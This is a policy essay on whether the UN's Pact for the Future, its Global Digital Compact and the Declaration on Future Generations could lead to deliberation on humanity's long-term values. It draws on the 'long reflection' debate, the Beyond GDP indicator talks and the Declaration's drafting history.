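# Could the UN's Pact for the Future and Declaration on Future Generations lead to deliberation on humanity's long-term values?

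## What it would mean to convene deliberation on humanity's long-term values

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging statement of political commitments, with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. Several UN initiatives came out of these texts or the negotiations around them. The Secretary-General proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations but has not filled the post. In August 2025 states also established an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

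Deliberation on humanity's long-term values would bring people together to consider what is ultimately worth pursuing or protecting over centuries. This differs from choosing policies to reach goals already agreed, such as deciding whether to cut carbon emissions by a tax or by permits. Whether a world without wild animals would be worse, even if every human in it were content, is a question of value that governments seldom put on an agenda.

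Interest in convening such a deliberation comes largely from philosophers who study catastrophic risk. Some of them propose that humanity should first make AI and the world safe, and only then settle the deepest questions of value in a "long reflection". Somebody would have to convene it, and the UN is an obvious candidate because nearly every state belongs to it. Toby Ord, who did much to popularise the long reflection, was one of the outside experts who advised on *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 report that led to the Pact.

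### The long reflection

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which divides humanity's task into three phases. The first is to reach existential security, where the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, and the third is to act on its conclusions. In a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord compared this order to putting out fires and installing alarms and sprinklers before working out how best to use what you have.

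The case for waiting is that some steps may be irreversible. Ord writes in his book that genetically altering human biology could lock in much of the future's course, and he wants humanity to be confident in its broad aims before taking any such step. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave settling other star systems as another example.

William MacAskill, also a philosopher, argues from past moral errors. In early statements gathered in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he observed that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet defended slavery as necessary for others to live well. MacAskill thought people today have probably made similarly serious mistakes without noticing. If so, they have reason to avoid locking in their present values and to put great effort into finding out what is right. He pictured ten billion people working on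 the problem for 10,000 years. They would not commit at the outset to any moral theory or method, only to things that look good on almost any view, such as better knowledge of the world and more capacity for empathy. AI systems might supply arguments, but humans would make the final judgement, at least at first.

The proposed lengths vary widely. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)", the Global Priorities Institute of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in another interview, of perhaps a million. The numbers matter less than the reasoning behind them, which is that little is lost by waiting, on a cosmic scale. MacAskill put the time left on Earth at between half a billion and a billion years. 10,000 years is one part in 100,000 of the higher figure, equivalent to about seven hours in a life of eighty years.

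MacAskill has since loosened the proposal. In *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, the research group where he works, he treats the long reflection as one version of a more general stage in which society is on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future contains. He contrasts this with utopianism, which fixes the destination now, and with solving urgent problems one at a time with no view of where society is heading. The conditions he lists include keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he welcomed a comparison with the American constitutional convention of 1787, where a few dozen delegates spent a summer agreeing on procedures that left most later choices open. Work like this can begin without halting history, so the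 looser version leaves more room for existing institutions.

### Whether anyone would convene it

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the original proposal is dangerous (Hanson 2021, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*). He argues that many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to social changes that would be extremely hard to undo. An authority that had to prevent all such change for centuries would need far more intrusive powers than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says it would amount to a world government. He argues that people would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

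A year earlier, Felix Stocker had raised related doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). He asked whether anyone could eliminate existential risk without first making the momentous decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform. He also doubted that moral philosophy makes progress away from the pressures of real life. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Long reflection*, adds that if reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, it may make little sense to speak of two separate stages.

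Ord anticipated part of this. He rejects a single global government, partly because it could lock in bad values, and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international constraints would be enough. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay defending the idea, says Ord never meant it as an exact plan and concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people think. That gives up most of what Hanson attacked and leaves a demand for serious collective thought before particular irreversible steps. Hanson himself allows that slowing change might be possible in a few areas for limited times. His argument is therefore a strong objection to a worldwide pause but only a weak one to a standing forum.

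The same essay suggests that AI could shorten the work, because machines might do more reflection in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand. If so, it is urgent to settle who convenes the discussion, since the decisions could arrive within the lifetime of present institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, warn that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. But speed does not solve every problem. One reader replied to the essay that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world, in morals as elsewhere, and that reflection should run alongside action. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues, more gloomily, that humans are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad, and need a long process of repair before they are given such powerful technologies.

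In a 2020 interview, Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection would just look like politics, tribalism included. Ord accepted that current political discourse falls far below what he has in mind. He wants conclusions that people a thousand years from now could be expected to share, not a truce that mirrors the present balance of power. But he thought careful conversation was possible for now, because hardly anyone is yet fighting over what the ideal future would be. This is a reason to begin early. It also suggests that a forum of governments would lose the conditions for careful conversation once large resources depended on the answer.

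MacAskill has become less hopeful about people's appetite for such deliberation. In his February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2026), he remarked that almost nobody today spends much time or money on ethical reflection. Some religious believers and committed ideologues might see open-ended reflection as a threat to their faith or cause, and future technology could let them shut out rival views entirely. Others accept an argument, such as one for vegetarianism, without changing how they live. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) addresses the problem of consent and maps the stakeholders to find practical routes to viatopia.

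There remains the question of whether reflection would lead to agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt it:

- People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health and wealth because these serve almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, the aims themselves come apart. A life designed for the greatest pleasure would look less and less like one designed to satisfy a person's preferences.
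- People conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the United States government had pressed it hard to do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
- Little reflection has happened so far. Two walkers who set out from one spot are still close after ten metres, whatever direction each took, and may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

AI advice would remove factual and logical mistakes, but it could still lead people with different starting points to different conclusions. MacAskill therefore puts more hope in compromise. Someone who cares most about the Earth's living things and someone who wants to fill distant star systems with happy lives could divide the territory, and both could get nearly everything they want. Ord said much the same in 2020, that if disagreement proves intractable, the aim is the best compromise people can reach.

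UN member states have already agreed that they want less poverty, better health and peace. These goods serve almost any ultimate aim, so agreeing on them is poor evidence that states share the same ultimate aims. States also have many motives to conform in diplomacy, which makes it hard to tell whether a state has changed its mind or made a concession.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, raises a different objection. He thinks a future controlled by careful, open-minded people needs protecting least, and that most of the expected suffering lies in futures where events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. Deliberation could still be worthwhile, but a forum that met only after the world was safe would miss the cases he fears most.

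Ord has his own doubts about official gestures. He told 80,000 Hours that it was probably good that states made a 1997 declaration on duties to future generations through the UN agency UNESCO. He said it showed that such conversations can happen within the UN, but that they do not always lead to anything. He was also unsure about national commissioners for future generations, who might lead to further action or might let governments feel that they had dealt with the matter.

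### Deliberation and three activities that resemble it

Deliberation here means an exchange of reasons in which participants may change their views about the question itself. International bodies do many useful things that don't meet this definition. One possible subject for deliberation is heritable gene editing, which alters embryos' DNA in ways that later generations inherit and falls within Ord's class of potentially irreversible steps.

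| Activity | What it involves | The question about heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Summarising evidence for decision-makers without recommending what they should want or do | How often does the procedure cause harm, and what might it do to a population over ten generations? |
| Coordination | Aligning the actions of states or agencies towards goals they already accept | How can states that ban the procedure keep clinics from moving across the border? |
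| Advocacy | Pressing a settled view or interest on those who decide | How can campaigners get governments to weigh the interests of people not yet born? |
| Deliberation | Exchanging reasons, with the question itself open | What about human nature, if anything, is worth keeping, and why? |

A panel of geneticists could fully answer the question about harm without answering the question about human nature. Officials who coordinate a ban have to take its purpose as given; if they openly questioned it, their governments would tell them that was not their job. Advocacy is easier to confuse with deliberation, because advocates also give reasons. But an advocate for future generations has already reached a conclusion and hopes to persuade others of it.

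The activities can support one another. People who deliberate about gene editing need an assessment of what it does, and an advocate may have put the subject on the agenda. A meeting can also shift from one activity to another, whatever its title. An event billed as a dialogue may consist of participants taking turns to read prepared statements.

### How the UN decides what its bodies do

The General Assembly is the UN's main representative body, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. It acts through resolutions, which can make recommendations to governments but generally do not bind them. Resolutions have more force within the UN, where the Assembly can use them to create a body, give the Secretary-General a task and approve the money for it. The Assembly can therefore require UN officials to organise a meeting for governments to reflect on their values, but it cannot oblige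 any government to do so.

The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrator and most visible diplomat. The office has influence because its holder can publish reports, appoint envoys and put proposals to states. But its freedom to act is limited, because UN officials and bodies work under mandates, which are tasks that member states assign by resolution or other decision. States can widen a mandate later, and officials can sometimes stretch one by interpreting it broadly.

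The Assembly adopts many of its resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote. States can dislike parts of a resolution as long as none objects strongly enough to demand a vote. When negotiators want consensus, a few determined governments gain much influence over the text, and drafters look for wording that people with opposed values can accept. This helps get a document adopted but suits deliberation less well, because wording that everyone can accept often hides where they differ.

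When the UN General Assembly "takes note" of a proposal, it acknowledges that the proposal exists. The Assembly stated in a 2001 decision that the phrase signals neither approval nor disapproval. A proposal that states have only taken note of therefore has no mandate.

### Five questions to ask of a mandate

A mandate that mentions future generations or promises a dialogue may still fall far short of deliberation on long-term values. Five questions help to judge how far short it falls.

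1. May it ask what is worth valuing? The answer usually lies in the wording of the resolution. If states have asked a body to promote agreed goals or to report evidence, an official who raises the question of ends can expect to hear that nobody requested it. A clear "no" here outweighs good answers to the rest, unless states are willing to change the mandate.

2. Who takes part? MacAskill's questions about viatopia include how widely to spread power and whether future generations or AI systems should have influence. At the UN the choice is usually narrower, between governments, appointed experts and accredited organisations. People not yet born can appear only through someone who claims to speak for them.

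3. Can participants change their minds? Diplomats speak on instructions from their capitals, and a delegate who hears a good argument from another delegation cannot simply adopt it. Experts who serve in a personal capacity have more freedom, provided that their task reaches the question at all.

4. What does it produce? A consensus text records what everyone could bear to sign. If compromise is the likeliest good outcome, as MacAskill thinks, then later participants will need something else: a record of the reasons people gave and of the points on which they still disagreed.

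5. Does it have the money and time to last? Ord and MacAskill think in centuries at the least. The UN approves its regular budget one year at a time, and since 2025 the Secretary-General has been running UN80, a programme of reform and cost-cutting in which new work has to compete with work that states have already ordered.

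## The Pact for the Future

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, its member states pledged to reinvigorate global action towards "the future we want" and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations. A year later, he proposed a Summit of the Future in *Our Common Agenda*. Germany and Namibia steered the negotiations on the main text, and leaders met for the summit in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. In *The Pact for the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2024), they reaffirmed the pledge and set out 56 actions to fulfil it.

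### The adoption

When the meeting opened, nobody was sure that the Pact would pass. Guterres had prepared three speeches, for approval, rejection and an unclear outcome, according to WHEC's *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Russia had tabled a late amendment, co-sponsored by Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. Russia complained of opaque negotiations and of disregard for the sovereignty and equality of states, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). The amendment would have barred intervention in any matter of national sovereignty. It would also have given primacy to deliberation between governments, at the expense of civil society and business, according to the United Nations (2024).

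The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed the seven as Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran. The Armenian news site 1lurer (2024) named China, Cuba, Iraq, Malaysia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among the states that abstained. States were deciding only whether to vote on the amendment, though some reports call this a vote on the amendment itself, or even on the Pact. They then adopted the Pact and both annexes by consensus. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said his country distanced itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact, especially over disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN's human rights office.

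The vote counts are little evidence of what states value, because states could vote without defending or attacking the Pact's goals. They are better evidence of how some governments might respond to a discussion of ultimate ends. A rule of non-intervention would give any government a reason to call such a discussion its own affair, and 22 states declined to help set that rule aside. They are a small minority, but there are enough of them to matter when drafters want consensus.

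### What the Pact contains

The main text has 84 paragraphs in five chapters. Each action opens with a promise that begins "We will", followed by a list of decisions. Some decisions give the Secretary-General a definite task, while in others states only "encourage" something or agree to "consider" it.

| Chapter | Actions | One of the things states decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and financing for development | 1–12 | To work towards closing the financing gap for development goals in poorer countries |
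| International peace and security | 13–27 | To recommit to the total elimination of nuclear weapons |
| Science, technology, innovation and digital cooperation | 28–33 | To combine science with Indigenous and local knowledge |
| Youth and future generations | 34–37 | To encourage governments to bring young people in their UN delegations |
| Transforming global governance | 38–56 | To intensify talks on enlarging the Security Council |

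The fourth chapter covers future generations less than its title suggests. All four of its actions concern children and young people who are already alive. In a single paragraph, states distinguish future generations from young people and agree that policy must take greater account of "the needs and interests of the generations to come" and balance these against the needs of people living now. They leave the details to the annexed Declaration. The wording assumes that the present generation knows roughly what those needs and interests are. This is reasonable for clean water or a stable climate, but less so for the questions that interest Ord and MacAskill, such as whether later generations would want us to have altered human biology.

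In the Pact's six technology actions, states treat science chiefly as a means to other goals. They want it to speed up development and reach poorer countries, and they worry that it will widen existing divides, especially between rich and poor countries and between men and women. They promise to bring human rights into the rules for emerging technologies and ask the Secretary-General to strengthen the UN's "futures thinking and foresight". None of these actions commits them to discussing which technologies humanity should want, or for what purposes. States take a similar approach to space in Action 56, where they agree to discuss new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources through the existing UN committee on outer space. Rules on who may use space resources could eventually affect the settlement of other star systems, but the stated concern here is safe and sustainable use.

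The governance chapter, the longest, covers the Security Council, the international banks and the UN's response to large shocks. Nearly all of it is about making institutions fairer or more effective at tasks they already have. In Action 42, states reaffirm that the General Assembly is the UN's "chief deliberative, policymaking and representative organ". A government that wanted the Assembly to debate long-term values could cite that phrase, but the decisions listed under Action 42 are about global challenges in general, peace and security, and how states choose the next Secretary-General.

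### Settled values and possible openings

Much of the Pact's introduction reaffirms existing commitments. States recommit themselves to the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that they set in 2015 on poverty, health, the environment and other issues. They describe sustainable development as "a central goal in itself" and say it "is and always will be" a central objective of multilateralism. With this ambitious claim about long-term value, states treat as settled a question that deliberation would open to discussion.

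Diplomats have a sound reason to keep such questions closed, because a government that wanted weaker human rights would welcome a chance to renegotiate them. Russia's complaint about the human rights office suggests that this danger is real. Still, states could add to a list of values without removing any, and four of the Pact's 56 actions might allow this.

In Action 11, states agree to support dialogue between cultures and religions. Participants may well discuss what is ultimately worthwhile, though states have already set the dialogue's purpose as promoting social cohesion and sustainable development. Action 46 has a promising title, which refers to "new and emerging challenges" to human rights, but its decisions deal with funding for the UN's human rights work and duplication between agencies.

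Action 12 offers a broader opportunity for deliberation. In it, states invite the high-level political forum, the UN's main meeting on sustainable development, to consider in September 2027 how to advance sustainable development "by 2030 and beyond". The Sustainable Development Goals expire in 2030, so governments will have to extend, amend or replace them. Although the invitation concerns how to pursue sustainable development, not whether it is the right goal, anyone who drafts new goals must decide what to include, and a government could use the occasion to propose something that the current 17 leave out.

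The fourth is Action 53, on measures of progress. It has advanced furthest, and it required people to decide what progress is.

### AI in the Global Digital Compact

In the Pact's main text, states agree to keep assessing the risks of military AI and to advance talks on autonomous weapons. The Compact, the first annex, covers civilian technology, and the last of its five objectives is to strengthen the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". States rely on what they had already agreed for the meaning of "benefit": international law, human rights, the SDGs and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

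They set themselves four tasks:

- to assess where AI is heading and what it implies, and to promote scientific understanding of it;
- to make national approaches to governing AI compatible, by sharing good practice and building common understanding;
- to help countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI systems and direct them towards sustainable development;
- to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight.

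Paragraph 56 turns the first two into specific commitments. States will establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to make evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They will also start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments "and all relevant stakeholders", to be held alongside existing UN conferences.

The Panel's job is assessment. The Dialogue could have gone beyond coordination, because the Compact sets its title, participants and timing but almost none of its agenda. A discussion of what kind of future AI ought to serve would have fitted under its "future directions and implications". States left the terms to a later negotiation, led by one developed and one developing country, which ended in a resolution in August 2025. In any case, a meeting held alongside another conference would leave participants little time to reconsider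 their views.

### Measuring progress beyond GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a given period. Simon Kuznets, one of the economists who devised it to measure output, warned that it was a poor guide to a nation's welfare, but governments came to treat it as a score. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, pointed out in May 2026 that road accidents can raise GDP.

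In Action 53, states asked the Secretary-General to appoint independent experts to recommend "a limited number" of sustainable development indicators that complement GDP or go beyond it. The experts were to build on the existing SDG indicators, and governments would then negotiate over the recommendations.

Guterres appointed 14 people in May 2025. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reported that they served in a personal capacity, which means that no government could instruct them. The co-chairs were Kaushik Basu of Cornell University and Nora Lustig of El Colegio de México. The other members included Joseph Stiglitz, who had co-led an inquiry into the same problem in 2009; the development scholar Naila Kabeer; the World Bank's chief statistician, Haishan Fu; and a senior official from Saudi Arabia's statistics authority. Most were economists or statisticians, and none held a post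 in philosophy or religion. That makes sense for a group that has to produce indicators, but it would be an odd selection for an inquiry into what makes a life or a society go well.

*Counting What Counts* (2026), the report of the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being" and proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. Fourteen measure current well-being, from household income and healthy life expectancy to loneliness and how safe people feel walking after dark. Six cover inequality and poverty. Another six track the resources needed for future well-being, which the Group divides into produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital. The remaining five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, which the Group calls foundational principles.

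The six on resources suit people who are unsure what their descendants will value. A country that passes on educated people, working institutions and living ecosystems enables its successors to pursue many different aims. MacAskill similarly wants to keep many futures possible, although the Group doesn't argue from uncertainty about values.

### Where the experts met questions of value

Most of the Group's choices started from values states had already accepted. Its framework follows the Charter, and close to half of the indicators come directly from the SDGs. Members looked for measures with an agreed method, regular data and wide coverage, and people they consulted warned them against politically sensitive or disputed ones. Choosing indicators this way takes skill and judgement, but little of it involves reconsidering what progress is for.

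The Group went further on the environment. It recognised that the planet has intrinsic value, apart from any use to people, and placed respect for the planet beside peace and human rights "in line with the Charter". The 1945 Charter does not mention the environment. This choice also affects measurement. If a country clears a forest and builds factories worth more money, simply adding up its wealth will show that it has become richer. The Group wanted separate indicators of environmental limits so that gains elsewhere could not hide such a loss, an error it calls a "sustainability mirage".

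This takes a side on a question of value, close to the question about a world without wild animals. But the members deal with intrinsic value in a few sentences and do not answer people who think nature matters only for what it does for us. According to the UN transcript of the meeting where the Group presented its report, Pakistan's delegate questioned why the experts had raised these three principles above the rest when they did not match the UN's own three pillars of sustainable development, peace and security, and human rights. Guterres had told the same meeting that the principles came directly from the Charter, and South Africa welcomed them on that ground. So the dispute was over what states had already agreed to, and nobody in that exchange argued about whether nature has value of its own.

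Members found it harder to combine the dashboard into one or a few headline figures that could be used alongside GDP. One option was to adjust average income for inequality, which requires a judgement about how bad inequality is. In the Atkinson index, one of the measures the Group considered, that judgement is represented by a number, usually written ε. In an invented example, two people in one country each earn $20,000, while in another country one person earns $10,000 and the other $40,000.

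| Aversion to inequality | Adjusted income, equal country | Adjusted income, unequal country |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 (none) | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| ε = 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| ε = 2 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

At zero, the adjusted figure is the ordinary average, and the unequal country is ahead. At one, it is the geometric mean, the square root of 10,000 times 40,000, and the countries tie. At two, it is the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the poorer person, and the equal country is ahead. Statisticians can calculate every row from the same incomes, but those incomes don't determine which row to publish.

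The Group acknowledged that any such combination "inevitably involves normative choices" and compared several ways of making them. Equal weights are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Experts or the public can discuss the weights, which makes the value judgements explicit, but the result depends on how the organisers frame the question and whom they invite. Researchers can also infer weights from what people already prefer, using surveys or statistical studies of life satisfaction.

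The second method comes closest to deliberation, but the Group preferred the third for its more ambitious option, an index covering income, inequality, health and the environment. The third method uses people's present preferences as data. It may be the fairest way to build an index, and it respects people's own view of their lives, but nobody has to give a reason for a preference or hear one against it. The index's weights would therefore reflect any moral errors of the kind MacAskill suspects.

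The Group reached no consensus on a headline indicator after what it called extensive deliberations. It published two options as illustrations, with their merits, but did not explain why members had disagreed. A later forum would need those reasons to take up the argument. The lack of consensus also has practical consequences. United Nations University, the UN's research arm, considers a headline index critically important because scattered indicators tend to become secondary priorities and fail to guide decisions.

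The experts chose indicators for values that states had largely agreed on, added a claim about nature, and stopped short of a single figure, which would have required ranking those values against one another. As independent experts they were free to rank them, but they had little reason to, since states had asked for indicators.

Two of the Group's recommendations could keep people discussing the larger question. The first is that civil society, universities, businesses and the media should support regular public dialogues, such as town hall meetings, after each country publishes its dashboard. The second is that a standing expert group should keep revising the indicators, because the Group expects that AI may dramatically change how people define progress. The experts would work under the UN Statistical Commission, where national statisticians set common standards. Volunteers in each country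 would therefore lead the open-ended discussion, while specialists in measurement handled the official revision.

### From experts to governments

The Group presented its report on 7 May 2026, and governments took over, with the ambassadors of Guyana and Spain as co-facilitators. Several delegations had received the text only a few days earlier, so first reactions were cautious. Nearly all the governments that spoke early in the meeting supported going beyond GDP in principle, but they wanted different things from it.

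Many developing countries hoped that new measures would improve their access to cheap loans and aid, which lenders often ration by income. Small island states wanted to protect a vulnerability index that they had already won. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not think the dashboard should mainly inform decisions about cheap loans. They also doubted that renegotiating the indicators in the General Assembly would be productive, and preferred to hand them to the Statistical Commission. Governments had money at stake from the first meeting, so the talks lacked the calm that Ord counted on for careful conversation.

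Atiq and Bizikova noted that a group of middle-income countries insisted in 2025 that the process was part of a political discussion about reshaping development. That could have led back to the question of ends, but so far the talks have concentrated on use. More than 160 submissions came in over the summer of 2026, and on 4 September Spain circulated a paper drawing on them. A summary by the United Nations (2026) shows support for a limited set of comparable indicators that each country could adapt. It also shows continuing disagreement over headline indicators, with some wanting none, some a few and some a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, with the aim of producing a General Assembly resolution.

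The United Kingdom's experience suggests that lists of indicators can change as people's concerns do. At a UN event in July 2026, British participants said the pandemic had led the country to give inequality more weight in its own measures, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care. People had learned something about what mattered and revised the measures to reflect it. But a domestic crisis prompted that change, and a negotiated UN text seems unlikely to change as readily.

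### Follow-up to the Pact

The wider follow-up has been modest. On 14 July 2026 the president of the General Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the whole Pact. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, reports that the meeting reaffirmed the path towards a review in 2028. By the time of the meeting, the proposed Envoy was on hold because it lacked funding and a decision by states. The European Commission had moved faster. In March 2026 it issued a strategy on fairness between generations, which it presented as a contribution to the Pact. It also plans its own index to track inequality between generations.

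States will review the Compact separately during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Heads of state and government are due to review the "overall implementation" of the Pact itself a year later. In September 2027, states will also discuss what should follow the SDGs. Canada, Australia and New Zealand want the Beyond GDP talks finished before then, so that the results can inform the next set of goals.

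## The Declaration on Future Generations

The Pact deals with future generations mainly in its second annex, the UN's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which consists of a preamble, ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. Tilbury quotes Guterres as saying that it committed states "for the first time" to taking their descendants' interests into account. But the UN's *Declaration on Future Generations* web page, which records the drafting, acknowledges "countless commitments" to future generations, going back to the UN Charter.

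Ambassadors Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica led the talks. The UN published four drafts in 2024: the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* in March, *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* at the end of May, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* on 2 July and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* on 13 August. Comparing them with the final text shows where governments disagreed.

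### Who future generations are and what states promised them

In the preamble, states define future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". The definition excludes today's children and has no time limit, so it covers both a child born in 2100 and someone alive 10,000 years from now. Governments can be fairly sure that the child will need vaccines and a school, but they know far less about the more distant person. That person may not even live on "this planet" if humanity has settled other star systems by then.

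States also say in the preamble that investing in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law is "the most effective way" to safeguard future generations. All four were UN aims long before 2024. If states are right, governments can serve the future by better keeping their existing commitments, and they have little reason to ask whether later people would want something else. States gave no argument for this claim, and it is least convincing for new kinds of choices. A peaceful, law-abiding country with a good human rights record could still alter its descendants' genes in ways they would regret.

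The ten guiding principles cover peace and international law, human rights, prosperity, solidarity between generations, the environment, technology, equality for women, participation by disabled people, the elimination of racism, and the multilateral system. States pledge in the thirteen commitments to act on many of these subjects and on others, such as culture, Indigenous peoples, migration, education, and health.

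Most of the Declaration's pledges would fit in any UN document. In *Broken Silence*, Javier Surasky (2024), an analyst who followed the negotiations, found the commitments in the third revision so general that their connection with future generations was unclear. He also pointed out that keeping them would benefit people alive now. This shared benefit is no reason to reject them, but such commitments give no guidance where the interests of the living and the unborn conflict.

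The nine actions are mostly about methods. States promise to use science, statistics and foresight, which is the systematic study of possible futures. They also promise to assess the long-term effects of policies, prepare for global shocks and get ministries to work together. Officials who do this will know more about what could happen, but they will still have to decide which outcomes are desirable.

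In the last action, states recognise the UN's "advisory and advocacy role" on future generations and take note of the proposed Envoy. They decide to hold a high-level plenary meeting of the General Assembly during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028. They also ask the Secretary-General to report to that meeting on how governments and the UN have implemented the Declaration.

### Needs and interests, not values

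The Declaration uses the phrase "needs and interests" eleven times and the word "value" once, in a passage about returning cultural property to the countries it came from.

As in the Pact, the phrase is adequate for basics such as clean water, but it helps less with decisions such as whether to dam the last wild river. People three centuries from now may regard that river as sacred, or as a source of electricity.

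Diplomats had good reasons to prefer the phrase. Governments with opposed beliefs can accept it, and it doesn't prescribe what future people should care about. But someone still has to judge what is in future people's interests, and under the Declaration today's governments do so. Beyond the basic necessities, their judgement depends on some idea of a good life.

Participants could discuss such ideas under either of two clauses on dialogue. One concerns dialogue between generations, which in practice means living "children, youth and older persons". Their conversations could easily turn to values, since older people have seen moral opinion change within their lifetimes. But states want this dialogue for narrower purposes, namely to safeguard needs and interests and to lay a foundation for prosperity. In the UN's first revision, states would have pledged to promote it. From the second revision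 onwards, the clause appears among the guiding principles instead. States undertake to "implement, institutionalize and monitor" the commitments but not the principles, so they have no specific duty to monitor whether such dialogue takes place.

The other clause, on intercultural and interreligious dialogue, is still a commitment, and in one respect it became more open. The dialogue has no stated aim in the final text, whereas in the UN's second revision its aim was "mutual understanding, tolerance and inclusion". A government could therefore cite this commitment to support inviting religious and secular thinkers to discuss what humanity should try to preserve over centuries. The Pact's action on dialogue between cultures is more restrictive, because states tied it to social cohesion and sustainable development.

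The omission may well have been an accident. In August the drafters attached the words about tolerance to a new passage on returning cultural property, and they were gone by the time negotiators finished rewriting it. Most of the paragraph now deals with museum pieces, manuscripts and monuments. The clause permits a discussion of values, but states named nobody to convene the dialogue and set no date or budget for it.

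In CIVICUS's *Civil society will help bring the UN Declaration on Future Generations to life*, Cecilia Schirmeister, who represents the Baha'i International Community at the UN, called the Declaration a platform for "healthy deliberation". She compared it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which also began as words on paper and gained influence through decades of work. Her hopes rest largely on civil society groups, which can start a discussion without a mandate but would have to find their own money and persuade governments to listen.

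### From the zero draft to the final text

Brandt and Wallace put the third revision under a three-day silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a delegation objects before the deadline. Several delegations objected to a total of 20 paragraphs, according to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024). On 9 September the two ambassadors sent the president of the General Assembly a revised text and admitted that it still lacked full consensus. One delegation had concerns about the paragraphs on families and on peace, and another about those on historical injustice and migration. In *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), Surasky thought consensus looked distant and expected a weak text. States adopted the Declaration less than two weeks after the ambassadors sent their revised text.

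| Subject | Zero draft | Later drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Future generations have "rights" to thrive | "Ability", then "opportunity" | "Opportunity" |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | August: "a safer world without nuclear weapons"; September: "the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" | No mention |
| Climate justice | States "guarantee" it | States note the importance of the concept, then its importance "for some" | Importance "for some" |
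| Past tragedies | No mention | States acknowledge them, then also remedy them | States take "effective measures to remedy" them |
| Families | No mention | Families contribute to sustainable development | "Family-oriented policies" do so too |
| Review | Several options, including a review every five years | Five-yearly review still an option in July | One meeting, in the 2028–29 session |

In the Pact, states recommitted themselves to eliminating nuclear weapons. Mexico's foreign minister, Alicia Bárcena, praised it for addressing "the imperative of a world free of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Adopt UN 'Pact for the Future'*. But states left this goal out of the final Declaration, although few promises bear more directly on whether future generations will exist. There they pledge only to promote peace "whereby conflicts and crises are resolved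 through peaceful means". Brandt and Wallace had warned that the Pact negotiations on the same issue might affect the Declaration's wording.

The change from rights to opportunity matters more for long-term values. In the UN's zero draft, states would have guaranteed future generations' rights to prosperity and to health, but by August the drafters had removed both. In the *Maastricht Principles*, some human rights experts argue that such rights already exist, because no human rights instrument limits rights to the present time. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008), the American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss warned that people who have only obligations to their descendants may act out of "noblesse oblige", like aristocrats being kind to the poor. If future generations have rights, she argued, living people must consider those generations' interests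 "from their perspective". That would oblige governments to think about what later people might value, whereas the final text lets governments rely on their own view of what is good for those people.

The negotiators took the unusual step of recording a disagreement in a consensus document, noting that the concept of climate justice is important "for some". Participants in a later forum would need this kind of record, but they would also need to know why some governments value the concept and others do not, which the Declaration does not explain. The two ambassadors' September letter is similarly unspecific, referring to "one delegation" and "another delegation" without naming either.

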